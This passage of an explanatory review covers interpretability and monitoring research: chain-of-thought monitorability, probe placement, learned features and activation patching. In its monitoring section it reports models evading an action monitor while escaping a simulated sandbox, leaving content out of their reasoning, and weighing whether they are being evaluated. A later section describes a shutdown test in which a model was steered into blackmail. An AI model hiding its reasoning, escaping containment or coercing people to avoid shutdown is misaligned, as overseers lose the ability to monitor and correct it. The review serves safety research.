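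However, the models often named the wrong concept after correctly detecting an injection, and apples were a common wrong guess. This seriously limits the use of self-reports as explanations, because a researcher asking why a model chose an answer needs to know what influenced it, not just that something did. Lindsey also warns that everything in a model's response other than the detection and the concept's name may be confabulated, meaning that the model invents plausible details.

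A model's scores for "yes" and "no" contain more evidence that it detected an injection than its written answer does. *Content-Agnostic* cites a 2025 study by Vogel in which smaller models denied noticing an injection even though their probability of "yes" rose. In the Qwen and Llama models, the ratio of "yes" to "no" read from the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its level without an injection, but later layers reduced it. A model can therefore say "no" while its hidden states distinguish an injection from a control.

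All of these experiments use artificial vectors, and the question includes a warning to look for them. Detecting an artificial vector differs from describing the ordinary causes of an answer, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how often a model's everyday explanations are right. Testing the explanations a model gives after its answer requires separate interventions.

### Reasoning as a warning signal

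Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. As with probes, a monitor only needs a signal that reliably accompanies the problem, so a chain of thought that mentions a harmful plan is enough. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

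Chains of thought have so far been fairly reliable evidence of misbehaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, report that reading them is an effective way to detect it in current reasoning models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that this can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. It also takes little extra work, since the model has already produced the text and another language model can read it without access to hidden states. But many of the same researchers doubt that the method will stay effective. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with authors from several competing laboratories, call it a "new and fragile opportunity".

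*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways for a monitor to go wrong. The reasoning may lack the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form that nobody can follow, or it may be perfectly clear and the monitor may still misjudge it. The paper trains models to write more informative reasoning by increasing conditional mutual information. For a prompt $x$, a chain of thought $c$ and a behaviour $y$ that the monitor wants to predict, this is

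$$I(y; c \mid x) = H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid x, c)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If the prompt alone leaves a 50% chance that the model will cheat, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the reasoning typically settles the odds at 89 to 11 one way or the other, the uncertainty falls to half a bit, and the reasoning has supplied the other half. Training raised monitorability both in models where it had declined and in models where it had not. It is not yet clear whether the gains survive further training.

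### Harder problems with nothing written down

A monitor can only read steps that the model writes. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that monitoring depends on were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated in May.

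One of the tests has models answer maths problems without written working. The institute rates each problem by the estimated time a student who is good at maths competitions would need to solve it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems at about the 40-minute level, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. A model can therefore do a computation that would take a strong student most of an hour without leaving any trace of it in the text. The test does not measure how often models skip written working when they are free to use it.

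Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they had trouble keeping it out when the reasoning was tens of thousands of words long. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

Records of a model's actions are not a safe substitute. The institute told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the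 most complex actions.

Models' behaviour in tests may be less representative than it used to be. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. This doesn't prove that it acted differently as a result, but OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. Telling a model that it is being observed can therefore change the evidence a researcher collects.

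### Why models need to write less

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes. It follows two quantities: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Reasoning without a chain of thought improved as the perplexity of the base model fell. A base model is a language model that has finished its initial training on text but not the later stages, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts new text:

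$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers have always tried to lower perplexity, because better prediction generally makes a model more capable. If the relationship holds, ordinary progress in training will make chains of thought less necessary, even if no developer wants that. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls both quantities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

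draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link and asks all the leading laboratories to publish the same comparison for their models. The evidence is mostly a correlation, and models with lower perplexity usually differ from others in size, data and design as well, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from better prediction as such.

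A model's design may matter too. A looped transformer passes the hidden states through the same layers several times before writing a token, which lets it do more reasoning steps without writing them out. draganover cites a press report that Astra works this way. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, notes that OpenAI disputes the report and says that Astra's shorter written reasoning was not intentional. However, in documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges a drop in how much incriminating information Astra's chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves.

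### Written reasoning or hidden states

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports the same trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop and use monitors that inspect hidden states directly. The trend is one reason the company's interpretability team has moved from its long-standing aim of fully explaining a network's mechanisms to safety work that should produce results within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on the team's tools for translating hidden states into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

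UK AISI puts more weight on the loss of visible reasoning, which it says no other method can yet fully replace. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. This is compatible with Lindsey's argument, since both expect written reasoning to become less informative and neither thinks a replacement is ready. *Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic, predicting that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job within a year. It sees no promising backup at OpenAI, although the company is investing in other methods.

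For now, even researchers who would rather rely on hidden states have a practical reason to keep chains of thought readable. They need labelled examples to train a probe for misbehaviour, and reading a model's written plan is often the easiest way to find out that it meant to do something wrong. If models stop writing down such plans, researchers will have fewer labelled examples for building the monitors that are supposed to replace reading chains of thought.

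## Why does choosing a layer, position or unit still involve guesswork?

Anyone building a monitor that reads hidden states has to choose which ones to read. Even with plenty of labelled examples, a researcher training a probe must choose a layer, a token position and a component. Someone who wants to describe a mechanism must also choose a unit to treat as one part of the network, such as a neuron, an attention head or a learned feature. There is no theory for deciding which choices are right, so researchers mostly follow convention, or try many places and keep the best.

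### 270 places for one probe

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines why some robots don't follow their instructions. It studies world action models, which predict both upcoming video and the movements a robot should make. A robot using such a model may reach for a white shoe when told to pick up the brown one, because that is what it did in training. The team asked whether the model's hidden states still encode which object the instruction names.

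The network has 30 layers, and each can be read at nine places: the queries, keys and values of one attention step, the outputs of two attention steps, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream at three points. The team fitted a separate probe at each of the resulting 270 places. For each patch of the camera image, the probe predicted whether the patch belonged to the object in the instruction or to another object the robot could have picked up.

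The count of 270 doesn't include some further choices. The model refines its prediction in ten steps, and the team read only the first. This was reasonable because the model computes the tokens for the first video frame the same way at every step. The team also excluded background patches, because a probe that always answered "not the target" would have been correct on 91.1% of all patches.

Ji and colleagues did not pick a winner. They averaged accuracy over all 270 places, which gave 51.5% for a model that mostly ignored instructions and 77.5% for a version they had retrained to follow them. Chance is 50%. They also compared the two models at each place separately, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false discoveries. It sorts the 270 p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$ of them, where $k$ is the largest number for which

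$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{270} \times 0.05$$

On average, at most 5% of the differences it accepts should be false. It accepted 257, all favouring the retrained model, so we should expect at most about 13 to be flukes.

This is a good way to find out whether two models differ, but it doesn't show where to read if you can only read in a few places. Later in the same project, the team had to choose a few layers at which to add a training signal that rewards a model for making the named object easy to decode. They chose layers 9, 19 and 29 to cover the shallow, middle and deep parts of the network. In one model, the added signal raised the success rate on a robot benchmark from 5.1% to 65.1%. Those layers were good enough, though others might have worked as well.

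### What luck can do with 270 tries

Many papers do report the best place, and that causes a statistical problem. Suppose that none of the 270 places contains any information about a property, and we test each probe on 100 yes-or-no items. Each probe is then guessing. Its score averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the probes guess independently, the highest score among $m$ of them, each tested on $n$ items, averages about

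$$0.5 + z_m \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

Here $z_m$ is the average value of the largest of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 2.04 for 30 draws and 2.84 for 270.

| Places tried | Best score with 100 test items | Best score with 1,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 60% | 53% |
| 270 | 64% | 54.5% |

So the best of 270 useless probes scores about 64% on average. On its own, a probe that is guessing has only a 0.33% chance of scoring 64% or more, so a researcher who forgot about the other 269 would think the result was convincing. The chance that at least one of them does so is

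$$1 - (1 - 0.0033)^{270} \approx 0.59$$

Cross-validation, which fits a probe on part of the data and scores it on the rest, does not solve this. It gives each probe an unbiased score, but the highest of the 270 scores still overstates how well that probe performs.

In a real network, the effect is smaller because neighbouring places are similar. The residual stream before and after an MLP differs only by the MLP's output, so probes at the two places will make many of the same mistakes. If 270 places behaved like 30 independent ones, the best score would average about 60%. No simple formula gives the best score to expect by chance, but a researcher can estimate it by repeatedly shuffling the labels, refitting all the probes and recording the best score.

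We can remove the problem by choosing the place on one set of examples and reporting its score on a fresh test set, where a useless probe scores 50% on average. Each test set works only once, though, because if we dislike the result and go back to try another layer, the test set becomes part of the search.

Luck also affects where a property seems to be located, even when the signal is real. If probes at ten layers all have a true accuracy of 90% and we test each on 100 items, the best score will be about 94% on average, and any of the ten layers could come first. Researchers might then conclude that the model represents the property at that layer, but a different layer would probably come first if they repeated the experiment.

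This doesn't undermine the main result of Ji and colleagues, because 91 of the 270 places in their retrained model reached at least 90% accuracy, far more than luck could produce. The risk of mistaking luck for a real signal is greatest when the data set is small and the best score is modest.

### Reading the last token

The most common convention for choosing a position is to read the last token of the prompt. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, which tested whether models represent how demanding a question is. They used 1,128 exam and student questions that educators had sorted into six levels, from recalling a fact to creating something new. They chose the last token because only it can attend to the whole prompt, and they left averaging over all tokens for later work.

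The argument is reasonable, but the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt without summarising it. The model uses that state to predict the next token, so information that isn't needed for that prediction can stay at earlier positions until an attention head retrieves it.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. They compared six ways of combining token positions. The last-token probe was consistently poor, and the best three methods averaged over every token, one with a plain average and two with weighted averages. Taking the highest-scoring token worked nearly as well on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because a few words there showed how serious the case was.

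Raimondi and Gabbrielli may still have read the right token. Their questions averaged 13 words, and their last-token probes passed 90% accuracy in every model, compared with about 17% for guessing. The last token of a short question may well contain most of the relevant information, but that isn't necessarily true of a long conversation.

The length of the text also affects which kind of average works. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect help with chemical and biological weapons while the model is still writing. Probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens raised false alarms when a harmless conversation used technical terms. The team instead averaged the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so that one alarming word could not decide the result, and penalised isolated spikes in harmless training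 examples. With false alarms fixed at 1%, their probes detected 35.55% more of the harmful exchanges than earlier probes of the same kind.

Those exchanges were about 3,000 tokens long. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, which were about 300 tokens long, the new method did slightly worse than the best probe that reads the whole text at once. He and colleagues suggest that short conversations offer less sustained evidence, but they also think the looser definition of "high-stakes" may be responsible.

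### Choosing a layer

McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of 80, which they chose by cross-validating an early version of their probe on their synthetic training conversations. When they later plotted accuracy for every layer, layer 30 scored highest, but they kept layer 31.

This hardly matters for a monitor. They tested the finished probes on other data sets, mostly of real conversations, so the search over layers didn't inflate the reported scores. They also used the development data to choose the type of probe. A weighted average with learned weights did best there, so they used it for the remaining experiments, though a simpler weighted average later scored slightly higher on the test data. But the peak at layer 31 doesn't show that Llama represents danger there, because a small change to the probe was enough to move the peak.

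Raimondi and Gabbrielli needed a single layer at which to compare four models. For each model, they found the first layer at which a probe reached 90% accuracy, which they describe as a practical threshold. This was layer 2 in the Qwen model, layer 4 in the Llama and DeepSeek models, and layer 11 in Gemma. They then used layer 5 for all four. Gemma doesn't reach the threshold until six layers later, so this choice compares the models at different stages. Raimondi and Gabbrielli caution that the threshold layer depends on the model and isn't a universal boundary.

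One remedy is to match layers by what they do, which here would mean comparing Qwen's layer 2 with Gemma's layer 11. But the match then depends on the 90% threshold, and a threshold of 85% or 95% might pair different layers. Another option is to read all the layers at once. He and colleagues joined the values from every layer into one long list and trained a single probe on it. This avoids choosing a layer, but the probe has about 262,000 weights, which gives it more room to memorise, and its results give little indication of where the information is.

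None of these methods would find the best layer for steering, which is often a different one.

### Fitting and scoring on the same prompts

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, show how quickly the number of these choices grows. They gave Gemma-2-9B a game in which it picked 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, or that choosing 2 would bring pleasure, with the intensity given as a number from 1 to 10 or a word from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They then looked for places in the model where a probe could read off the pain, pleasure and intensity described in the prompt.

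The researchers examined 16 layers, four components in each layer and the last five token positions, for a total of 320 places, and reported the best score for each component. These were the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, which they say was enough to obtain results, so the "late" layers in their findings are only about a third of the way through the network.

They also fitted and scored each probe on the same prompts, which they disclose, and they make no claim about new prompts. But their templates yield only 36 different pain and pleasure prompts, while each hidden state in this model has 3,584 numbers. With so few examples, a linear probe can nearly always find a perfect split, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. They report perfect separation of pain from pleasure in every component, but we would expect that result whatever the model had computed. The model surely does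 register whether it has just read "pain" or "pleasure", but the scores aren't evidence of that.

The scores for worded intensity have a similar weakness, because each is a rank correlation over only eight phrases. Correlations between unrelated rankings of eight items average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the highest of 16 independent tries would typically be about 0.65. At the last token, the best scores for pain were only slightly higher, at 0.71 to 0.74. The best scores for pleasure were 0.83 to 0.86, which is harder to attribute to chance, though fitting and scoring on the same phrases could have raised those too.

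Their results depended on token position. At the last token, the difference between pain and pleasure had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.86 with the model's scores for "2" or "3", depending on the component. When they searched the last five tokens, the best correlation rose to about 0.985 in all four components. The peak was at the second-to-last token every time, in layer 12 or 13. Chance alone would not usually produce such consistency, although searching five times as many places must raise the maximum somewhat. The four components also aren't independent, since the residual stream after a layer contains the outputs of two of the others.

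Bianco and Shiller also intervened, and neighbouring layers sometimes gave opposite results. A large push towards pleasure at layer 12 or 14 strengthened the model's preference for "2" over "3", as expected, but a push of the same size at layer 13 weakened it. If they had tested only layer 13, they would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the direction of the effect, which is a good reason to choose where to intervene before looking at the results.

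### The residual stream or what feeds it

Most probing papers read the residual stream because it carries everything the earlier layers have written. He et al. tested whether it is the best place to probe by training the same probe on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. They measured log-space AUROC, which gives more weight to performance at low false-alarm rates. The table shows how many percentage points they gained by using attention or MLP outputs instead of the residual stream.

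| Model | Biology, best alternative | Chemistry, MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 (attention) | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6 (MLP) | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4 (attention) | 10.9 |

The gains of roughly 7 to 12 points come only from MLP outputs on chemistry data. On biology data, the best alternative gained less than 4 points, and which alternative was best depended on the model. In Llama, the MLP outputs scored 3.5 points below the attention outputs on biology data and about 2 points below the residual stream. He and colleagues are right that the usual choice can reduce accuracy a lot, but they have not found a component that is always better.

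It is odd that probes do worse on the residual stream at all. They read every layer together, and the difference between the residual stream after one layer and after the next is exactly what the attention and MLP steps added. A linear probe can compute that difference with suitable weights. It can't separate the attention part from the MLP part, which may explain some of the gap. The rest probably has to do with training the probe, since a small signal in one MLP's output may be hard to find once it is added to much larger numbers. If so, the results show which values are easy for a probe to use more than they show where the model stores its knowledge of chemistry.

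### Letting the output choose

All these choices rely on how well a probe predicts a label. Another approach is to judge each candidate by whether using it preserves the model's behaviour.

A vision-language model may split one picture into more than a thousand tokens, and it runs faster if it discards most of them. To decide which to keep, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAR*, used attention weights from the part of the model that processes the picture. But different attention heads in that part give high weight to different tokens, and accuracy varied widely depending on which head's weights the researchers used.

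They therefore tried each head in the final layer, as well as the average of all the heads. For each candidate $h$, they discarded tokens according to its weights, ran the reduced model on $n$ examples, and compared its answers with those of the full model:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}\left(y_i^{(h)}, y_i^{\text{full}}\right)$$

Here $y_i^{(h)}$ is the reduced model's answer to example $i$, and $y_i^{\text{full}}$ is the full model's. For questions about a picture, the similarity is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. For requests to locate an object, it measures how much the two predicted boxes overlap. The method doesn't need correct answers because it compares the reduced model only with the full model.

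With about 90% of the image tokens removed, using the chosen head instead of the average of the heads raised accuracy at locating objects from 54.8% to 62.5%, but raised accuracy on questions about images only from 78.5% to 79.3%. The best head depended on the model and the kind of task. In two models whose late layers had attention sinks, the team also used the same test to choose the layer.

This rule has a clear advantage over picking the heatmap that looks most sensible, because a head that highlights the wrong tokens will change the answers. It still searches over many candidates, so the chosen head's score needs a fresh test set. The rule is also specific to its purpose, which is finding a head whose weights are a good guide to which tokens can be removed. Jiang and colleagues found such a head, but the rule could choose it even if the model never uses its output to locate anything,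 as long as its weights happen to cover the right parts of the picture.

### Neurons or learned features

Choosing a unit is harder than choosing a layer, because there is no fixed list of candidates. The neuron was the obvious first choice, because the MLP's non-linear function acts on each neuron separately and anyone can look up the texts that activate it most.

Many neurons respond to unrelated things, so it is hard to say what it means when one of them is active. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

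The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of them. Suppose a network has only two numbers with which to keep track of three topics. It could give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only the second topic comes up, the two numbers are −0.5 and 0.87. The dot product of this pair with $d_2$ is 1, and with either of the other directions it is −0.5. A later layer can ignore the negative results and correctly detect topic 2. But a researcher who looks only at the first number can't tell topic 2 from topic 3, because both give −0.5. The scheme also depends on topics being rare, because if all three come up together, the directions add up to zero and the information is lost.

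If this is how networks work, then single neurons are the wrong thing to read, and researchers should look for the directions. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each hidden state from a few learned features, try to find them. A common version minimises

$$\left\| x - \sum_k f_k d_k \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |f_k|$$

where $x$ is the hidden state, $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, $f_k$ is how active that feature is, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many features. This made it possible to find features with much clearer meanings than most neurons have. A transcoder is a close relative that imitates what an MLP does to its input, also using a few features at a time.

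But learned features also involve guesswork, because they depend on $\lambda$ and the number of directions, which someone has to choose. With a larger set, one feature for a colour may split into several for the colour in different contexts. A general feature can also fail to activate on examples it seems to describe, because a more specific feature activates instead. The rebuilt hidden state also never matches the original exactly, and the missing part might matter.

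In tests, ordinary supervised methods often detect a concept or steer with it better than sparse autoencoders do when researchers have labelled examples of it. Features that look interpretable can also appear in networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing, because some of the structure in the input text remains after the network's random computations. A feature with a clear meaning is therefore not enough to show that the network learned the corresponding concept.

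These problems have revived interest in neurons. Studying neurons doesn't require a second network or introduce reconstruction error, and two researchers working on the same model will have the same list of neurons. Polysemanticity may also be less of an obstacle than it seems if the aim is to explain one prompt. A neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean is hard to interpret in general, but if the prompt is in Korean, it's easy to guess which of these matters.

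*do we need sparsity afterall*, a write-up of about 20 hours of exploratory work on Gemma-2-2B, compared neuron activations across related prompts and steered the neurons directly, without training a sparse autoencoder. Narrowing the search to neurons with a causal effect revealed roles, such as tracking an entity, that were not apparent in the full population. The write-up concludes that sparsity helps but is not strictly necessary for limited kinds of causal interpretation, and warns that this may not hold beyond the cases tested.

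Learned features seem more useful for exploring what a model might represent when nobody has labels for it. For a narrow question about one behaviour, starting with neurons takes little effort and avoids relying on a second network to define the units. Either way, the researcher still has to work out what the unit does, and the texts that activate it most can be a poor guide.

### Two features that look green

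In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), three Anthropic researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, and it answered "Green". Several learned features were active, including two that looked almost the same. Both responded most strongly to code that mentions the colour green, directly raised the scores of output tokens related to green, and were active on the same token of the prompt, in similar middle layers.

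When the researchers suppressed Feature B, the answer changed to "Red". When they suppressed Feature A, nothing happened.

To find out why, they ranked each feature's connections to later features by strength, adjusted for how often the connected features are active together in real text. Feature A fed into features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. Feature B fed into features for naming colours, including one that makes the model write the word "green".

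If Feature A is about green as a code, suppressing it should matter when the question asks for a code. The researchers tested this by asking for the hex value of green. Suppressing Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. So the usual description of Feature A was accurate, but it left out the detail that distinguishes the two features.

The researchers then checked whether connections help more generally. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which suppressing only one of them changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank each group from most to least likely to have that effect, and varied what information it had. The score is the position of the correct feature, rescaled to run from 0 for first place to 1 for last:

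$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

Random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most activating texts | 0.457 |
| Texts and favoured output tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and later connections | 0.381 |
| Texts, output tokens and later connections | 0.355 |

With the activating texts alone, the ranking was barely better than chance. This shows that descriptions based on texts can fail badly when a model has several features for similar things. The groups were difficult by design, so the result doesn't show that such descriptions are usually worthless.

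Connections helped only slightly. In a group of four, a score of 0.457 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.4 and a score of 0.355 to about 2.1. Opus ranked each group several times with the features in different orders, but there were only ten groups, so a few lucky ones could account for the difference. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

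The researchers also tried the method on a well-known safety test, in which an AI assistant learns that someone plans to shut it down and that the same person is having an affair, so it could blackmail them. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern talking about it. Boosting that feature made the model resort to blackmail, and boosting the others had no effect.

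That impressive prediction could keep a safety team from watching the wrong feature. But boosting a feature can't show whether that feature is responsible when a model blackmails someone unprompted.

### The same head on another task

A label that is right on one task may be wrong on another. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models short lists of facts about which arrows exist between three points, A, B and C. They instructed the models to say either whether a path ran from A through B to C or whether an arrow ran directly from A to C. The facts stayed the same, so any change in how the models used them had to come from the instruction.

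In one study, researchers slightly changed the output of an attention head and measured how later parts of the network responded. In a small Falcon model, changing the question more than doubled one head's influence on a later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 on their scale. The same head's influence on another head went from −0.0145 to 0.001, close to zero. Patterns of influence also changed in the four other models they tested.

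A second experiment asked Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B to report whether a particular arrow existed. The researchers left the written instruction unchanged but edited an early hidden state so that the models read a different fact from the one the prompt asked for. The same heads then responded to the other fact. For each prompt, the researchers also estimated how a later head responds to changes in an earlier one, with and without the edit. Using the estimate that matched the current task, instead of the average of the two, reduced the error in predicting the later head's response by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

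Mohapatra and Bassett followed only three heads and one later site in most of these comparisons, and they chose models partly because they could find heads in them with a measurable effect on the answer. We therefore don't know how common such changes are among ordinary heads. But their results are a problem for anyone who hopes to label each part of a network once and reuse the label later. For example, Yao and colleagues described head L14H7 using a prompt about the language of France. Someone would have to test the head again to learn what it does when the prompt asks how many letters "France" has.

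## When does changing an internal value show that it matters?

Researchers usually test what an attention head does by changing its output and checking whether the model's answer changes. But the conclusion can depend on what they replace the original value with, how they measure the change and how much of a hidden state they edit. An edit can even produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

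### Three runs and a comparison

Activation patching takes three runs of the model. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head L14H7 supplies the country in the France prompt.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The official language of France is", and the researcher saves the head's output.
2. In the altered run, which most papers call the corrupted run, the model reads the same prompt about Japan.
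3. In the patched run, the model reads the Japan prompt again, but the researcher replaces the head's output with the one from the France prompt.

If the answer moves towards "French", the head's output carried something about France that later layers could use. To measure how far it moved, researchers often take the logit difference (LD), which here is the score for "French" minus the score for "Japanese":

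$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{altered}}}$$

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the altered run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75, so restoring this one head recovers three quarters of the gap between the two prompts. Researchers usually repeat this for every head or layer and look for the largest effects.

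### How the method changes the map

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that some projects used zeros as replacement values, while others used the average over a data set. A head may never produce either value in normal use, so later layers may respond to it abnormally. Using a value from another real input partly avoids this problem.

The results also depend on how researchers alter the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two common methods. One replaces the key words with similar ones, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". The other keeps the words but adds strong random noise to their embeddings. When Zhang and Nanda used noise to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked clearly around layer 16, which seemed to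 show where the recall happens. When they replaced words instead, the peak was barely noticeable. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

They also studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had traced this behaviour to a group of attention heads. Name movers copy the name they attend to, and S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. On unaltered sentences, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to "Mary". When the researchers added noise to the second "John", the name movers gave 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John".

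Zhang and Nanda found that restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", but only 49% of it after they used noise instead. They suspect that noise disrupts the name movers as well as removing information. If so, results based on noise partly reflect how a damaged model behaves.

Different measures can also identify different heads as important. Head 11.10 lowers the score of the correct name. In the altered run, that name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which here required a fall of more than 0.027. The measured fall was 0.022, so they missed the head when they used probability. They found it with the logit difference, which can keep falling after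 a probability has almost reached zero. The logit difference also doesn't change when a head raises the scores of all names equally.

The choice of measure also affected how much more important the subject's last token seemed than its middle tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the total effect at the last token was 4.33 times the total at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

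Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones where possible and measuring effects with the logit difference. They also advise patching single layers before groups of layers, because patching neighbouring layers together produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the summed effects of patching them separately. They suggest altering different words in turn, since changing the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while changing the first two names found all three with almost every method.

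### Restoring a value or removing it

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying a clean value into the altered run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying an altered value into the clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary.

Its example is a simplified circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A neuron in the circuit needs input from both an attention head and the token embeddings. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring only one of its inputs does not, because the other is still missing. Disrupting the neuron or either input loses the answer. A researcher who only restores values, one at a time, would therefore find the neuron but miss its inputs. A researcher who only disrupts values can miss two heads that supply the same information, because removing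 either one alone changes nothing.

More recent studies often patch in both directions and add controls. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) used 128 calibration questions to choose one layer at each of two token positions, then kept those choices fixed when patching on 512 questions from a different data set. It also added random vectors of the same length as the real edits, to measure how much a random disturbance there changes the answer. To check the procedure, it replaced hidden states with themselves, which should have no effect.

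*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) set a threshold in advance for calling a patch specific. The researchers copied a hidden state from a prompt that states a constraint explicitly into prompts where the constraint applied and prompts where they had removed it. The patch counted as specific only if it raised the log-probability gap between the right answer and a tempting wrong one by more than 1 where the constraint applied, and changed the gap by no more than 1 where the constraint had been removed. This guards against a patch that pushes every prompt towards the same answer. But they patched at the layer where a probe worked best, which is often a poor place to intervene.

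### An edit that works for the wrong reason

Careful controls are especially important when researchers edit only part of a hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the output equals $h_2$. On real inputs, $h_1$ varies between −1 and 1, while $h_2$ is always 0, so the output is always 0 too. $h_1$ does not affect the output.

If one input has the state (−1, 0) and another has (1, 0), replacing the whole first state with the second leaves the output at 0. This is the right result, because the difference between the inputs does not affect the output.

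Now replace only the component along the direction (1, 1). With $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the state $h = (-1, 0)$ and the other input's state $h' = (1, 0)$, the patched state is

$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v = (-1,\ 0) + (1,\ 1) = (0,\ 1)$$

The output moves to 1 because the edit has connected $h_1$, which contains the difference between the inputs, to $h_2$, which controls the output. Copying $h_1$ alone leaves the output at 0, and copying $h_2$ alone changes nothing, because $h_2$ is 0 for both inputs. A researcher who had searched for a direction with a large effect might wrongly conclude that the model uses (1, 1) to pass on the difference.

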